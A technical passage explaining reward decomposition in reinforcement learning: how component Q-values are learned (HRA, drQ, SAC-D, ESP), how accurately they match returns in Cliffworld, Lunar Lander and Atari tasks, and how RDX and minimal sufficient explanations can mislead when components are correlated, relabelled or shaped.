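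A low enough discount factor removes the problem. For deterministic tasks where the agent can undo every move and no reward is negative, Laroche and colleagues prove that there are no attractors if γ is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions. With four actions, that limit is 1/3, which discounts a reward ten steps away to almost nothing.

Their experiment used Pac-Boy, a maze with 75 possible fruit positions, two randomly moving ghosts and one component per fruit position. With HRA's rule and γ at 0.9, Pac-Boy went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With γ at 0.4, the same rule played almost perfectly, but it failed when the researchers added noise to the rewards. With γ at 0.9, a rule that bootstraps from the action with the highest summed value, as drQ does, was also near-optimal and was much less affected by the noise.

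Bootstrapping from a random next action also avoids attractors. Van Seijen and colleagues tried this in a task where the agent collects five fruits on a 10 × 10 grid, and it gave HRA its best results. An agent can therefore perform well with component values that add up correctly to the return of an agent that moves at random, rather than to its own. In the two-step example, this rule would value L at (3, 5). Laroche and colleagues found that agents trained this way were too timid around danger. Such an agent would avoid crossing a bridge, for instance, because a random walker would fall off.

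### Why drQ converges to the right values

Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that drQ's component values converge to the returns that the optimal policy earns in each component. The theorem covers the tabular case under the usual conditions for Q-learning. The agent must update every state-action pair infinitely often, and the learning rates must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The proof first shows that the sum of the components converges, then that each component does.

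For the sum, add up drQ's targets across the components. They all use the same next action, $a^{+}$, which has the highest composite value, so

$$\sum_c\big[r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a^{+})\big]=r+\gamma\sum_c Q_c(s',a^{+})=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The right-hand side is the target of ordinary Q-learning, so the composite values converge to the optimal ones by the standard proof. Laroche and colleagues used the same identity to show that their version of the rule leads to the optimal policy. HRA's targets don't satisfy the identity, because each component's target uses that component's own next action.

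Convergence is harder to prove for the individual components. The standard proof relies on a contraction, meaning that the update, averaged over chance, shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. A single component under drQ has no such guarantee early in training, because its target depends on which action has the highest summed value, and a change in another component can change which action that is. In the two-step example, suppose the early composite estimates are 5.9 for x and 6.0 for y. The component-1 target for L then comes from y and is close to 6. If the component-2 estimate for x rises slightly, x becomes the best action and the target drops to about 0.

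These jumps eventually stop. A tabular problem has finitely many states, so if each state has a unique best action, there is a smallest gap in value between the best and second-best actions across states. Once every composite value is within half that gap of its limit, the greedy action in every state is optimal and no longer changes. From then on, each component's update evaluates one fixed policy. This update is a contraction, so the component converges to its true value under that policy.

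Ties between actions complicate explanation. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, examine agents that learn a separate value for each objective and break ties at random. Two actions can tie in total and still differ in every objective, so the values the agent learns for the step before are a blend of the two outcomes. They show that this blend can lead an agent to a bad choice if the agent combines its objectives non-linearly. An agent that adds up its objectives with fixed weights avoids this problem, because every blend of tied outcomes has the same total.

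But an RDX shows more than the total. If R has its original value of (5, 4) and y gives a reward of (10, 0), y ties with x. L is now worth 10 and R is worth 9, so the agent takes L. If it then takes x, L's component values are (0, 10) and the RDX is (−5, +6), which attributes the choice of L to component 2. If it then takes y, the RDX is (+5, −4), which attributes the choice to component 1. If it tosses a coin, the RDX is (0, +1). Each RDX is accurate for an agent that breaks the tie that way. If an agent breaks ties at random in training but always takes x afterwards, its composite value for L will be correct but its component values will be wrong.

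### The Cliffworld experiment

To test the rules, Juozapaitis and colleagues built Cliffworld, a grid small enough to calculate the true component values exactly. It has four reward components: cliffs (−10), gold bars (+10), treasure (+1 for one chest and +15 for another) and a monster (−20 in the text, −2 in a figure caption). An episode ends when the agent reaches a cliff, a monster or a treasure. The best policy goes around and along a range of cliffs to the larger treasure while avoiding the monster.

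They trained an agent with each rule, using a separate linear network for each component. Each network's only input was the agent's position, which made it close to a lookup table. The discount factor was 0.99, and the agents explored a lot at first and then at a constant rate of 10%. At intervals during training, they extracted each agent's current greedy policy, computed its exact component values from the grid's known rules, and measured the average absolute difference between the learned and exact values. They averaged scores over five runs, with ten test games at each point.

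The drQ and drSARSA agents learned the optimal policy, and their deviation fell almost to zero. The HRA agent failed to learn it, and its deviation stayed large. drSARSA's success is a little surprising, given the objection about exploration. The paper presents its experiments as supporting that objection, but the drSARSA values in Cliffworld were close to the truth and qualitatively identical to drQ's. The experiment is therefore good evidence against HRA but weak evidence for preferring drQ to drSARSA.

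The decomposition also showed why HRA failed. In the cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent went right into the wall instead of up, and stayed in that cell until the episode ran out, so it never collected the gold or the treasure. Its treasure values were similar to the other agents', but it also predicted a gold reward for each of the three actions that would not end the episode. Each component's estimate assumed that the agent would later collect that component's reward. Delaying the treasure by one step reduces its value by at most 0.15 at this discount factor, so even heavily discounted gold made every other action look better than going up. This is an attractor of the kind that Laroche and colleagues described.

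### Errors that remain under neural networks

The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, which an agent needs when there are too many states for a table. The deep version of drQ still bootstraps from the best action for the sum of the components, and it learns each component with a network that may share layers with the others. Other deep methods also bootstrap from that action. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) contrasts one of them, RD² (2020), with HRA.

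In Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues report the same ranking as in Cliffworld. Their drQ and drSARSA agents landed safely and consistently, while the HRA agent got steadily worse and preferred to crash because crashing ended penalties such as fuel cost. They had no exact values for comparison in this task, but some of HRA's values were obviously wrong. Components that can only be penalties, such as the one for high velocity, had huge positive values. They traced this to Adam, a widely used algorithm for adjusting a network's weights, whose adaptive step sizes can produce small positive values early in training. These errors then grow because the training targets reuse the network's own estimates. They report no comparison run with another optimiser, so the diagnosis is plausible but not demonstrated. They note that the error would have been hard to spot from the sum alone.

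MacGlashan and colleagues found two further errors in Lunar Lander using SAC-D, an actor-critic algorithm that learns component values for its current policy. Most component values matched the returns the agent collected, but the predicted landing value flattened near the end of each episode while the true landing return kept rising. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before giving the landing reward. The agent's observations don't change during the wait, so the network has to predict the same value at every step. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 100 is worth about 78 when it is 25 steps away, so the correct value rises by about 22 over those steps.

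MacGlashan and colleagues fixed this with a new input that counts the steps since the lander stopped moving. They recorded 2,000 episodes from one trained policy and fitted two networks to the landing returns, one with the new input and one without. They then tested both on the last 25 steps of 200 further successful landings. With the new input, the root-mean-square error fell from 5.61 to 1.05, and the correlation between prediction and return rose from 0.521 to 0.996. Neither network used bootstrapping, so the choice of next action can't explain the original error or the improvement; the original input lacked information needed to predict the return.

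The second error was in the crash component, whose true value can never be positive. After the agent had learned to land, its predicted crash values drifted back and forth across zero, most strongly when the researchers cut its store of past experience from a million steps to 20,000. They removed the positive values by capping the training target at zero and penalizing positive predictions. This made the values easier to read but didn't change the agent's performance. It also corrected only the sign of the values, so the agent could still predict −0.1 when the true value is −5.

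An accurate composite value doesn't guarantee accurate component values, because errors can cancel. If the speed estimate is 3 too high and the safety estimate 3 too low, the total is exact. Something like this may have happened in Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Falls were so rare in the training data that SAC-D predicted their consequences badly, and the errors were large enough to destabilise learning. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that the ordinary algorithm, which learns only the sum, was less affected because the positive reward for moving forward partly cancelled the control penalty.

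Some errors matter less for an explanation than for a forecast. An RDX subtracts one action's component values from another's, so if the landing value is 10 points too low for both actions, the error cancels out. But when two actions have similar values, a small error can reverse the apparent preference. In the fruit-and-lightning grid of Erwig and colleagues, the preferred move led by only about 0.02, so an error of 0.03 in a single entry would be enough to reverse it.

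Comparing predictions with collected returns, as MacGlashan and colleagues did, also tests only the actions the agent took. An RDX relies just as much on the value of the action the agent rejected. Checking that value requires forcing the delivery robot onto the long route, letting its policy take over from there, and measuring what it earns. This problem did not arise in Cliffworld because the exact values covered the rejected actions too.

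### What the evidence covers

These measurements date from 2017 to 2022 and come from mazes, one small grid and a few simulated control tasks. In 2026, *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* still presents drQ in its explanation of reward decomposition. A good result in Cliffworld is weak evidence that component values are accurate in a wireless network or a chemical plant, where nobody can compute the exact values to check them.

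*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits the forecast by time step instead of by component, predicting the reward, or the chance of some event, at each step ahead. Its learning method builds the forecast for ten steps ahead from the one for nine steps ahead, so an estimate never serves as its own target and errors can't reinforce themselves as they did in Lunar Lander. The paper proves that the method converges, and the method can also forecast what would follow an action the agent didn't take. A forecast for a particular step is easier to check than a discounted total over a whole episode, because it can be compared with what happened at that step.

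Component values can therefore be accurate. Tabular drQ is guaranteed to learn accurate values in the limit (ties aside), but with neural networks accuracy has to be measured for each agent and component. Accuracy doesn't settle whether the values are the reasons for an action, however. In Cliffworld, HRA predicted gold that the agent was never going to receive, yet without that prediction the agent would presumably have gone up to the treasure. Conversely, exact values can have no effect on the choice of action, as with the coin-tossing robot.

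## If an agent acts on the summed values, are the components the causes of its actions?

The coin-tossing robot never uses its component values to choose an action. If component values ever cause actions, they do so in a greedy agent, which picks the action whose component values have the largest sum.

For such an agent, the RDX is an exact account of the last step of the computation. Its entries sum to the margin *m*, the composite value of the chosen action minus that of a rival. Deleting component *c*, whose entry is $\Delta_c$, at decision time leaves a margin of $m-\Delta_c$, so the preference reverses exactly when $\Delta_c>m$. One can therefore use the RDX to work out how deleting any component would affect the choice between those two actions, without running the agent. If the agent has more than two actions, predicting its choice requires an RDX against each rival, because a deletion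 can give a third action the highest value.

*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports the numbers for one such choice. The agent plays Gopher, an Atari game in which a farmer protects carrots from a gopher. The reward has two components, 0.8 for hitting the gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. In one state the agent prefers moving left (LEFT) to moving left while pressing the fire button (LEFTFIRE).

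| Action | Gopher | Ground | Composite value |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEFT | 0.882 | 0.683 | 1.565 |
| LEFTFIRE | 0.486 | 0.730 | 1.216 |
| RDX | +0.396 | −0.047 | +0.349 |

Without the Gopher values, LEFT totals 0.683 and LEFTFIRE 0.730, so the agent would prefer LEFTFIRE. Without the Ground values, it would still prefer LEFT, by 0.882 to 0.486. The preference for LEFT is also fairly robust, since both Gopher values would have to shrink to about 12% of their size to reverse it. So the agent prefers LEFT to LEFTFIRE because of the gopher, in the usual sense of "because". The game has other actions, such as UPFIRE, and one of them might have the highest total once the Gopher values are removed.

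Lu and colleagues instead argue for the gopher's influence by noting that the Gopher entry is larger than the Ground entry. That isn't enough to show influence, because if the Ground entry had been +0.047, the Gopher entry would still have been larger, but the agent would have chosen LEFT without it. They also suggest that the agent moves left to collect a double reward by striking upward as the gopher emerges. A higher Gopher value after LEFT is consistent with this explanation, but also with any other sequence of moves that earned as much from the gopher. They acknowledge that some of their interpretations are subjective.

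The MSX supports a similar inference about groups of components. The advantages in MSX⁺ exceed all the disadvantages combined, so a greedy agent would keep its preference even if every other advantage disappeared. Juozapaitis and colleagues show a Lunar Lander state near the pad in which the agent prefers firing the main engine to doing nothing. Two shaping rewards, for velocity and for distance to the pad, dominate the MSX. If they are the only members of MSX⁺, the agent did not need its landing or crash values to prefer the main engine. This is the best support for their claim that shaping rewards controlled the agent's decisions. They report the same pattern at other decision points but give no count.

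### Wrong values can still be causes

This argument does not require the values to be accurate. In the two-step example where R gives (7, 6), HRA's RDX of (−1, +4) for L over R was a poor forecast, but it correctly explains why the agent chose L. HRA values L at (6, 10), so without component 2 the agent would compare 6 for L with 7 for R and take R.

Suppose we replaced HRA's values with accurate ones for the policy the agent actually follows. The RDX would then be (−7, +4), which sums to −3. These values favour R, the action the agent rejected, so they can't explain why it took L. The explanation has to include the false 6 in component 1. If that 6 were corrected to 0, L's summed value would be 10 against R's 13, and the agent would take R.

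The same holds for the HRA agent in Cliffworld that pushed against a wall next to the treasure. Its forecast of gold was false but still kept it there. Without the gold values, the exact HRA values favour going up, 15 to 14.85.

Juozapaitis and colleagues write that HRA's explanations "can be misleading", because its values don't reflect what its policy earns. Yet they defend the MSX's use of the drawbacks the agent predicts by writing that this information "is ultimately what the preferences are based on". Both statements are right, because the first concerns what the policy earns and the second concerns why the agent acts. The RDX will mislead someone who takes it as a forecast and expects the Cliffworld agent to go and get the gold. But it does explain why the agent keeps hitting the wall, as Juozapaitis and colleagues found.

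Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) report a milder error of this kind in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. Their agent plays a simplified strategy game in which it must attack one of the objects on the map every turn. It has a separate network for each of six reward types, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly forts, and acts on the sum of their values. The learned policy appeared never to attack a friendly unit unless it had no other option, but the friendly-damage values for attacks on enemies were often highly negative. Anderson and colleagues call this paranoia and attribute it to the random moves that SARSA's values take into account. The exaggerated penalties were included in the sum, and whether they changed any of the agent's choices depends on how much they differed between actions.

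### Large values that cause nothing

Only differences between actions affect a greedy choice. Suppose the delivery robot's battery component included an extra 50-point penalty for every trip, whichever route the robot took. Its battery values would fall from 5 and 3 to −45 and −47, and battery would have by far the longest bars on a chart of component values. But the RDX would be unchanged, and the robot would still take the short route if the battery values were deleted. If the friendly-damage values in the strategy game had been equally negative for every action, they would not have affected what the agent attacked.

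An RDX removes the shared part automatically, while in a chart of each action's values the viewer has to subtract it by eye. The shared part can still matter to an earlier decision. If the robot could have stayed at the depot, the 50 points would have counted against setting out.

A value shared by all the actions also distorts measures of how decisive a choice was. Lu and colleagues follow earlier work and focus on "critical" states, where the best action's Q-value exceeds the second-best by 10% or 15%. By that measure the robot's original choice, 12 against 9, is very clear, with a 33% lead. Adding 100 to both totals cuts the lead to about 3%, although the choice is no less secure.

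### Small margins

The action gap is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. It is often small because an agent can make up for a poor move on the next step. In Cliffworld, an error of just over 1% would reverse the order of the values 15 and 14.85. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) introduced learning rules that widen the gap while preserving the optimal policy. In its experiments, the gap was central to how well greedy policies performed with approximate values.

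Errors in the component values can add up when the components are summed. If each of *n* component values is off by at most ε, a composite value can be off by *n*ε and the difference between two composites by 2*n*ε. In the Gopher example, where *n* is 2 and the margin is 0.349, LEFT stays ahead as long as every value is within 0.087 of the truth. Much smaller errors could change the result of the ablation. Deleting the Gopher values reverses the choice only because LEFTFIRE leads by 0.047 on Ground, less than a third of the reward for filling one hole. An error of 0.024 in each Ground value could account for that lead, in which case an agent with accurate values would choose LEFT with or without the Gopher component.

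The RDX is still accurate about the agent as it stands, because the agent did add up these values. But a person who hears "because of the battery" will take it as a fact about batteries, when the cause may have been a small error in the battery network's output.

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how easily such choices change. They trained two kinds of Q-learning agent on 15 Atari games and compared each agent's greedy actions before and after a learning update. In states drawn from the agents' stored experience, one update changed the greedy action about 9% of the time for one kind of agent and 6% for the other. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000.

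Late in training, when performance was flat, about 5% of greedy actions still changed with each update, even in Pong, where the policy was arguably optimal. Most switches were between actions with different effects. Neither training on a fixed set of experience nor replacing bootstrapped targets with observed returns removed the effect. Widening the action gap by artificially lowering the values of the non-best actions reduced it substantially. Schaul and colleagues think the most likely cause is a combination of noisy learning and deep networks, in which an update for one state can alter the values of every other state.

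The study examined ordinary Q-values, so applying its result to decomposed ones is an inference, though a natural one, since the composite value is an ordinary Q-value. Two copies of an agent that are one update apart could easily choose different routes in the same state. Each copy's RDX would exactly explain its own choice, and the reasons might be opposite. An explanation such as "because of speed" then applies to one saved copy of the network. A designer who wants to describe the trained agent more generally could compute the RDX for several successive copies and rely only on the entries that keep their sign.

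Later work has looked for ways to control this instability. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how changes in a value network and changes in a policy network feed each other during training. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, study separate training runs, which can earn similar returns and still behave differently. Their analysis concerns Boltzmann policies, which choose actions at random with probabilities that depend on the Q-values:

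$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

The temperature α sets how random the choice is. Hussing and colleagues prove that if α is at least 1/κ times the largest disagreement between two runs' Q-values in a state, the KL divergence between their policies there (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) is at most 2κ. Other runs' Q-values aren't available during training, so their algorithm instead uses the disagreement between two value networks within one run, and raises the temperature where they disagree. Across 18 simulated control tasks, it made the policies from separate runs up to a hundred times more similar by this kind of measure. Performance held up, but learning took somewhat more experience. The theorem concerns composite values, so two runs could satisfy its condition and still have quite different components.

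Boltzmann policies also suit component explanations rather well. The logarithm of the odds of one action over another is

$$\ln\frac{\pi(a_1\mid s)}{\pi(a_2\mid s)}=\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_c\Delta_c,$$

so every RDX entry contributes to the odds in proportion to its size. A greedy robot takes the short route with or without its battery values. A Boltzmann robot at a temperature of 1 takes it 95% of the time with them and 73% without. Battery has a measurable influence there, and no tiny difference can flip the policy from one action to the other outright.

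### What a component's label leaves out

A component's name identifies the reward its network learned to predict, not the information the network uses to predict it. The network for the Ground component receives the whole screen and can use anything there that helps it predict hole-filling rewards.

Lu and colleagues found a possible case of this. For an agent with ordinary reward decomposition, they made a saliency map of each component value, showing which parts of the screen most affect the network's output. In a state where the agent had just filled a hole, the map for the Ground value highlighted the scoreboard. Filling the hole raises the score, so the network seems to respond to an effect of the reward instead of its cause. When Lu and colleagues trained a network to predict the immediate reward as well, the map for that prediction highlighted more relevant areas, though still not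 precisely the right ones.

If the Ground value depends on the scoreboard, the agent still adds it to the other values, and deleting it has the same effect as before. But the explanation "it moved because of the holes" would be wrong about what determines the Ground value. Changing the digits on the scoreboard could change the agent's choice even if the holes stayed the same.

The evidence is weak because it comes from one state in one game, and saliency maps have a poor record as causal evidence. Lu and colleagues themselves cite a study of the game Breakout in which the highlighting around a tunnel disappeared when researchers mirrored the nearby bricks, contrary to the theory that agents learn to aim for tunnels. A better test is to alter the scoreboard and see whether the Ground value changes.

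Anderson and colleagues built their saliency maps by altering one property of an object at a time, for example by turning a friendly object into an enemy or removing a tank, and recording how much each component value changed. This shows what a component value depends on for a given action. To explain a choice, the same test has to be run on the difference between two actions' values, since a feature that raises both equally doesn't affect which one the agent chooses.

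### Building predictions into the choice

Component values can also be forecasts that the agent never uses. The step-by-step forecasts in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, which can also be split by reward component, may be perfectly accurate without affecting the policy. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) point out that a difference between two forecasts can't soundly explain an agent's preference if the agent may not consider those forecasts, and they design an agent that must consider them.

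Their embedded self-prediction (ESP) model works in two stages. A first network predicts, for each action, the discounted future total of several features that a designer has chosen, such as fuel use or change in altitude. These needn't be rewards. A second network, the combining function, receives only those predictions and turns them into a Q-value:

$$\hat Q(s,a)=\hat C\big(\hat Q_F(s,a)\big).$$

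The agent takes the action with the highest result. The predictions are called "self-predictions" because they are about the agent's own greedy policy. Reward decomposition is the special case in which the features are the reward components and the combining function is a plain sum.

By design, the state can affect the agent's action only through the predictions, so two actions with identical predictions get identical Q-values. Lin and colleagues also train the two networks separately. The error in the Q-value adjusts only the combining function, so it can't train the prediction network to encode other information in a prediction labelled "fuel".

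They call an explanation sound if its contributions add up to the difference between the two actions' Q-values. When the Q-value is a sum of components, the differences between the components meet this condition automatically. For a non-linear combining function, they use integrated gradients, which averages the output's sensitivity to each prediction along a straight line from the rejected action's predictions to the chosen action's. Each prediction's contribution is that average multiplied by the difference in the prediction between the two actions.

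Soundness in this sense is weaker than faithfulness. For example, a hypothetical courier robot values a route at the expected number of parcels delivered times the fee per parcel, plus the expected remaining battery charge.

| Prediction | Route A | Route B | Difference | Average sensitivity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 4 | 2 | +2 | 2 | +4 |
| Fee per parcel | 3 | 1 | +2 | 3 | +6 |
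| Battery | 0 | 5 | −5 | 1 | −5 |
| Q-value | 12 | 7 | | | +5 |

The contributions add up to the margin of 5. The fee contributes 6, which outweighs the battery's 5, so the MSX contains only the fee. But if route A kept its higher fee and had the same two parcels as route B, it would be worth 6 and the robot would take route B, so the fee is not sufficient. With a plain sum, removing an advantage lowers the margin by exactly its entry in the RDX. Here, removing the parcel advantage lowers the margin by 6, although its contribution was 4, because parcels and fees are multiplied together.

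The accuracy of the predictions also needs separate evidence, and Lin and colleagues supply some. They tested ESP agents in Lunar Lander, in Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and in Tug of War, a two-player strategy game they built on StarCraft 2. At intervals during training, they simulated the outcome of every available action, including the ones the agent would reject, and compared the results with its predictions. The errors were small by the end of training in all three. The ESP agents performed as well as ordinary agents in the two control tasks, and as well or better in Tug of War. The paper also proves that a tabular version converges to the optimal policy with nearly accurate predictions if the features carry enough information and the agent updates its learning targets infrequently enough.

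The drawback is that someone has to choose the features. Lin and colleagues took most of theirs from variables that the simulators already provide, and used either 17 or 131 for Tug of War. They argue that the effort is worthwhile where people need explanations, and that many applications already have meaningful features.

Some of Lin and colleagues' most useful explanations concern the agent's mistakes. In Cart Pole, the agent correctly pushed the cart left when it was about to run off the right-hand end of the track. In the mirror image of that state it pushed left again, toward the edge, and the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) consisted of predictions about keeping the pole upright. In Tug of War, an agent facing an unfamiliar opponent put almost nothing into defending the lower half of the map and lost. Its predictions showed that it could have defended there, but its forecast of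 the damage it would do in the upper half outweighed this. The researchers found that it had probably never lost that way against its training opponent, and they suggest training against more varied ones. The explanation identifies the forecast that tipped the decision, but the contributions can't show whether training against different opponents would correct that forecast.

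## How do correlated components mislead?

For a greedy agent, the RDX lists the exact terms of the sum that determined its choice. People can still draw the wrong conclusion from it when components are correlated, meaning that their values rise and fall together, or in opposition, across the available actions. The examples below use the delivery robot, with a different reward in each.

### Redundant components

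Suppose the designer rewards the robot for both driving fast and arriving on time. A robot on a fast route usually arrives on time, and here both components are higher for the short route by the same amount.

| Component | RDX (short minus long) | Margin if deleted | Shapley value for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuality | +6 | +1 | 1/2 |
| Speed | +6 | +1 | 1/2 |
| Safety | −5 | +12 | 0 |

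The short route wins by 7. Punctuality or speed alone is enough to outweigh the loss of safety, so MSX⁺ contains only one of them. Their values are equal, and Juozapaitis and colleagues break such ties by lexicographic order. P comes before S, so the explanation is that the robot took the short route "because of punctuality". If the designer renamed that component "timeliness", the stated reason would become speed.

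A dispatcher who hears "because of punctuality" may expect the robot to take the long route once punctuality stops counting. But the short route still leads by 1 if only punctuality is removed, or only speed. The choice reverses only when both are removed, which leaves the short route behind by 5. Anyone who tested the components one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Such pairs occur in practice. The nine Lunar Lander components of MacGlashan and colleagues include one for each leg touching the ground, and a level landing earns both at about the same time.

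Shapley values, which average each contributor's effect over every order of joining, avoid the arbitrary tie-break. Here, a set of components scores 1 if its entries add up to a preference for the short route, and 0 otherwise. Whichever twin joins first raises the score from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/2. Safety never changes the score, so it gets 0. If the twins had been worth only +3 each, the robot would have needed both to outweigh safety, and the values would be 2/3 for each twin and −1/3 for safety. Shapley values therefore distinguish two reasons that are each sufficient from two that are both necessary, which the MSX can't do when it lists only one of them.

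These values depend on a convention for what the robot does when it can use none of the components. The table gives the empty set a value of 0. It would be just as reasonable to assume that the robot tosses a coin without any components, which gives the empty set a value of 1/2 and makes the Shapley values 1/3, 1/3 and −1/6. Beechey and colleagues note that the empty set is often given a value of zero and sometimes a fixed baseline.

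### Components that cancel

The robot can now choose between driving fast and driving slowly. Its reward includes a large bonus for progress and a large motor cost, and both grow with speed.

| Component | Fast | Slow | RDX (fast minus slow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 100 | 90 | +10 |
| Motor cost | −98 | −89 | −9 |
| Safety | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Composite value | 2 | 1.5 | +0.5 |

On a chart of component values, the bars for progress and motor cost are nearly 200 times as long as the margin that decides the choice. The minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) is that the robot drives fast because of progress, despite the motor cost. Decision-time ablation is consistent with this, since the robot would drive slowly if the progress component were removed.

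Suppose the learned motor cost of driving fast were 1% larger, at −98.98. Driving fast would then be worth only 1.02, so the robot would drive slowly. Its RDX for slow over fast would be −10 for progress, +9.98 for motor cost and +0.5 for safety. Motor cost alone does not outweigh the lost progress, so MSX⁺ would contain both motor cost and safety. A 1% change in one number would thus reverse both the action and the reasons for it. A 1% error in any of the other three large values could do the same to the choice if it went in the right direction, since even the smallest, 89, would move by 0.89, more than the original gap of 0.5 between the two actions.

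An error of 1% is good for a learned value. When MacGlashan and colleagues gave their network the extra input it needed to predict landings in Lunar Lander, its error was still about 1% of the landing reward. Opposing components are also common, because designers often write a bonus for doing something and a penalty for the effort. The designer could merge progress and the motor penalty into one component, worth 2 for fast and 1 for slow. The chart would then show how close the decision was, but not the trade-off the designer may have wanted to see.

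### Relabelled components

Splitting a component can lengthen the MSX, as with the robot's speed component earlier, but it can also change the stated reason entirely. In this example, a designer splits the safety component into collisions and near misses.

| Component | RDX with one safety component | RDX after the split |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | +8 | |
| Collisions | | +4 |
| Near misses | | +4 |
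| Speed | +7 | +7 |
| Energy | −6 | −6 |
| MSX⁺ | Safety | Speed |

Before safety is split, safety and speed can each outweigh energy's disadvantage of 6, and MSX⁺ contains safety because it is larger. After the split, speed is the only component that exceeds 6 on its own, so it replaces safety in MSX⁺. The robot behaves as before, but the explanation for its action has changed from safety to speed.

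Designers divide the same reward differently. For Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues used eight components, and MacGlashan and colleagues used nine. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Lunar-Lander* has four: one for crashing or landing, one for all the shaping rewards, and one each for the main and side engines. An agent could perform the same under all of these schemes but have MSXs that differ in length and members.

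### How much freedom does the designer have?

Splitting a component is only one way to relabel a reward. In general, a designer can take any reward term $g(s,a)$ out of one component and add it to another:

$$R_1'=R_1+g,\qquad R_2'=R_2-g.$$

The total reward doesn't change, so neither do the composite values or the optimal policy. But the component values do. Write $G^{\pi}(s,a)$ for the discounted sum of $g$ that the policy π collects after taking *a* in *s*. The first component value rises by $G^{\pi}(s,a)$ and the second falls by the same amount, so

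$$\Delta_1'=\Delta_1+G^{\pi}(s,a_1)-G^{\pi}(s,a_2),\qquad \Delta_2'=\Delta_2-G^{\pi}(s,a_1)+G^{\pi}(s,a_2).$$

The designer can make this shift as large as they like. Choose any bounded function $G(s,a)$ and set

$$g(s,a)=G(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[G(s',a')\big],$$

where *s′* is the next state and *a′* is the policy's action there. When these rewards are added up along the agent's path, each later term cancels against the one before it, and the sum is exactly $G(s,a)$. For a given policy, any list of entries that adds up to the margin is therefore the accurate RDX of some decomposition.

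In the report's first example, the short route had an RDX of +5 for speed, +2 for battery and −4 for safety. Suppose the designer adds 9 points to the long route's speed component and subtracts 9 from its safety component. The RDX becomes −4 for speed, +2 for battery and +5 for safety, and the MSX now gives safety as the reason the robot drove through the crowded yard.

The best reply to this objection is that no sensible designer would put a 9-point bonus for the slow route under "speed", because the labels mean something to people. But their meanings don't settle every case. A penalty for driving fast near pedestrians could go under "speed" or "safety", and each choice would give a different RDX. The entries therefore describe the agent only in terms of the categories the designer chose.

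The margin stays the same however the designer labels the components, and so does the effect of removing a particular set of reward terms from the sum. In the relabelling example, removing all the safety terms leaves a margin of 1 whether the designer lists safety as one component or two. A claim about a named group of reward terms is therefore safer than a claim about which bar is longest.

The argument also assumes that the learning rule evaluates every component under the same policy. HRA doesn't evaluate them this way, so relabelling the reward can change what an HRA agent does. With neural networks, how the reward is divided can also affect how quickly the agent learns. Two agents with the same total reward have the same optimal policy, but training might not reach it, so they may end up with different policies.

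### The exception: potential-based shaping

One type of reward term can move between components without changing any RDX. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards a designer can add to a task without changing its optimal policy. Their answer was the discounted difference in a potential Φ, which can be any function of the state, such as minus the distance to the goal:

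$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The rewards add up to something simple along any path:

$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and leave only −Φ(s), where s is the agent's current state. This requires that γ is below 1, the potential is bounded, and the potential is zero once an episode ends. The current state is the same whichever action the agent takes, so the shaping shifts every action's value by −Φ(s), and this shift cancels in the RDX for any policy.

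There are no other exceptions. A term leaves every RDX unchanged only if its value $G(s,a)$ is the same for all actions in each state. If we call that common value $-\Phi(s)$, the formula for $g$ gives $g(s,a)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]-\Phi(s)$, which is potential-based shaping averaged over the next state.

Ng and colleagues studied adding reward to the total. They proved that any added reward other than potential-based shaping may lead to a suboptimal policy unless one knows more about the environment. In a particular environment, other changes can also be harmless, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set that preserves optimal policies. But a change can preserve the best action without preserving the RDX. For example, a bonus for the action that was already best leaves the choice the same but lengthens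 one of the RDX's bars.

A component with an RDX entry of zero everywhere may still have greatly affected how the agent learned to act. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as a learner without it whose initial Q-values are set from the potential. Without that head start, an agent might never have found the landing pad in the available training time, but the finished agent's RDX would not show this.

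### Do shaping rewards govern the lunar lander?

This bears on the best-known finding from decomposed Q-values, by Juozapaitis and colleagues, that shaping rewards almost entirely governed their Lunar Lander agents. They thought the agent's choice in the state near the pad should depend mostly on avoiding a crash, and they took the dominance of the shaping rewards as a warning to practitioners, who ultimately want to optimise the environment's own reward.

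If the shaping had been potential-based, each shaping component would have had its own potential, and with accurate values its entry in every RDX would have been zero. Any nonzero bars for these components would then have come from learning errors. How to read the bars therefore depends on how the environment computes its shaping.

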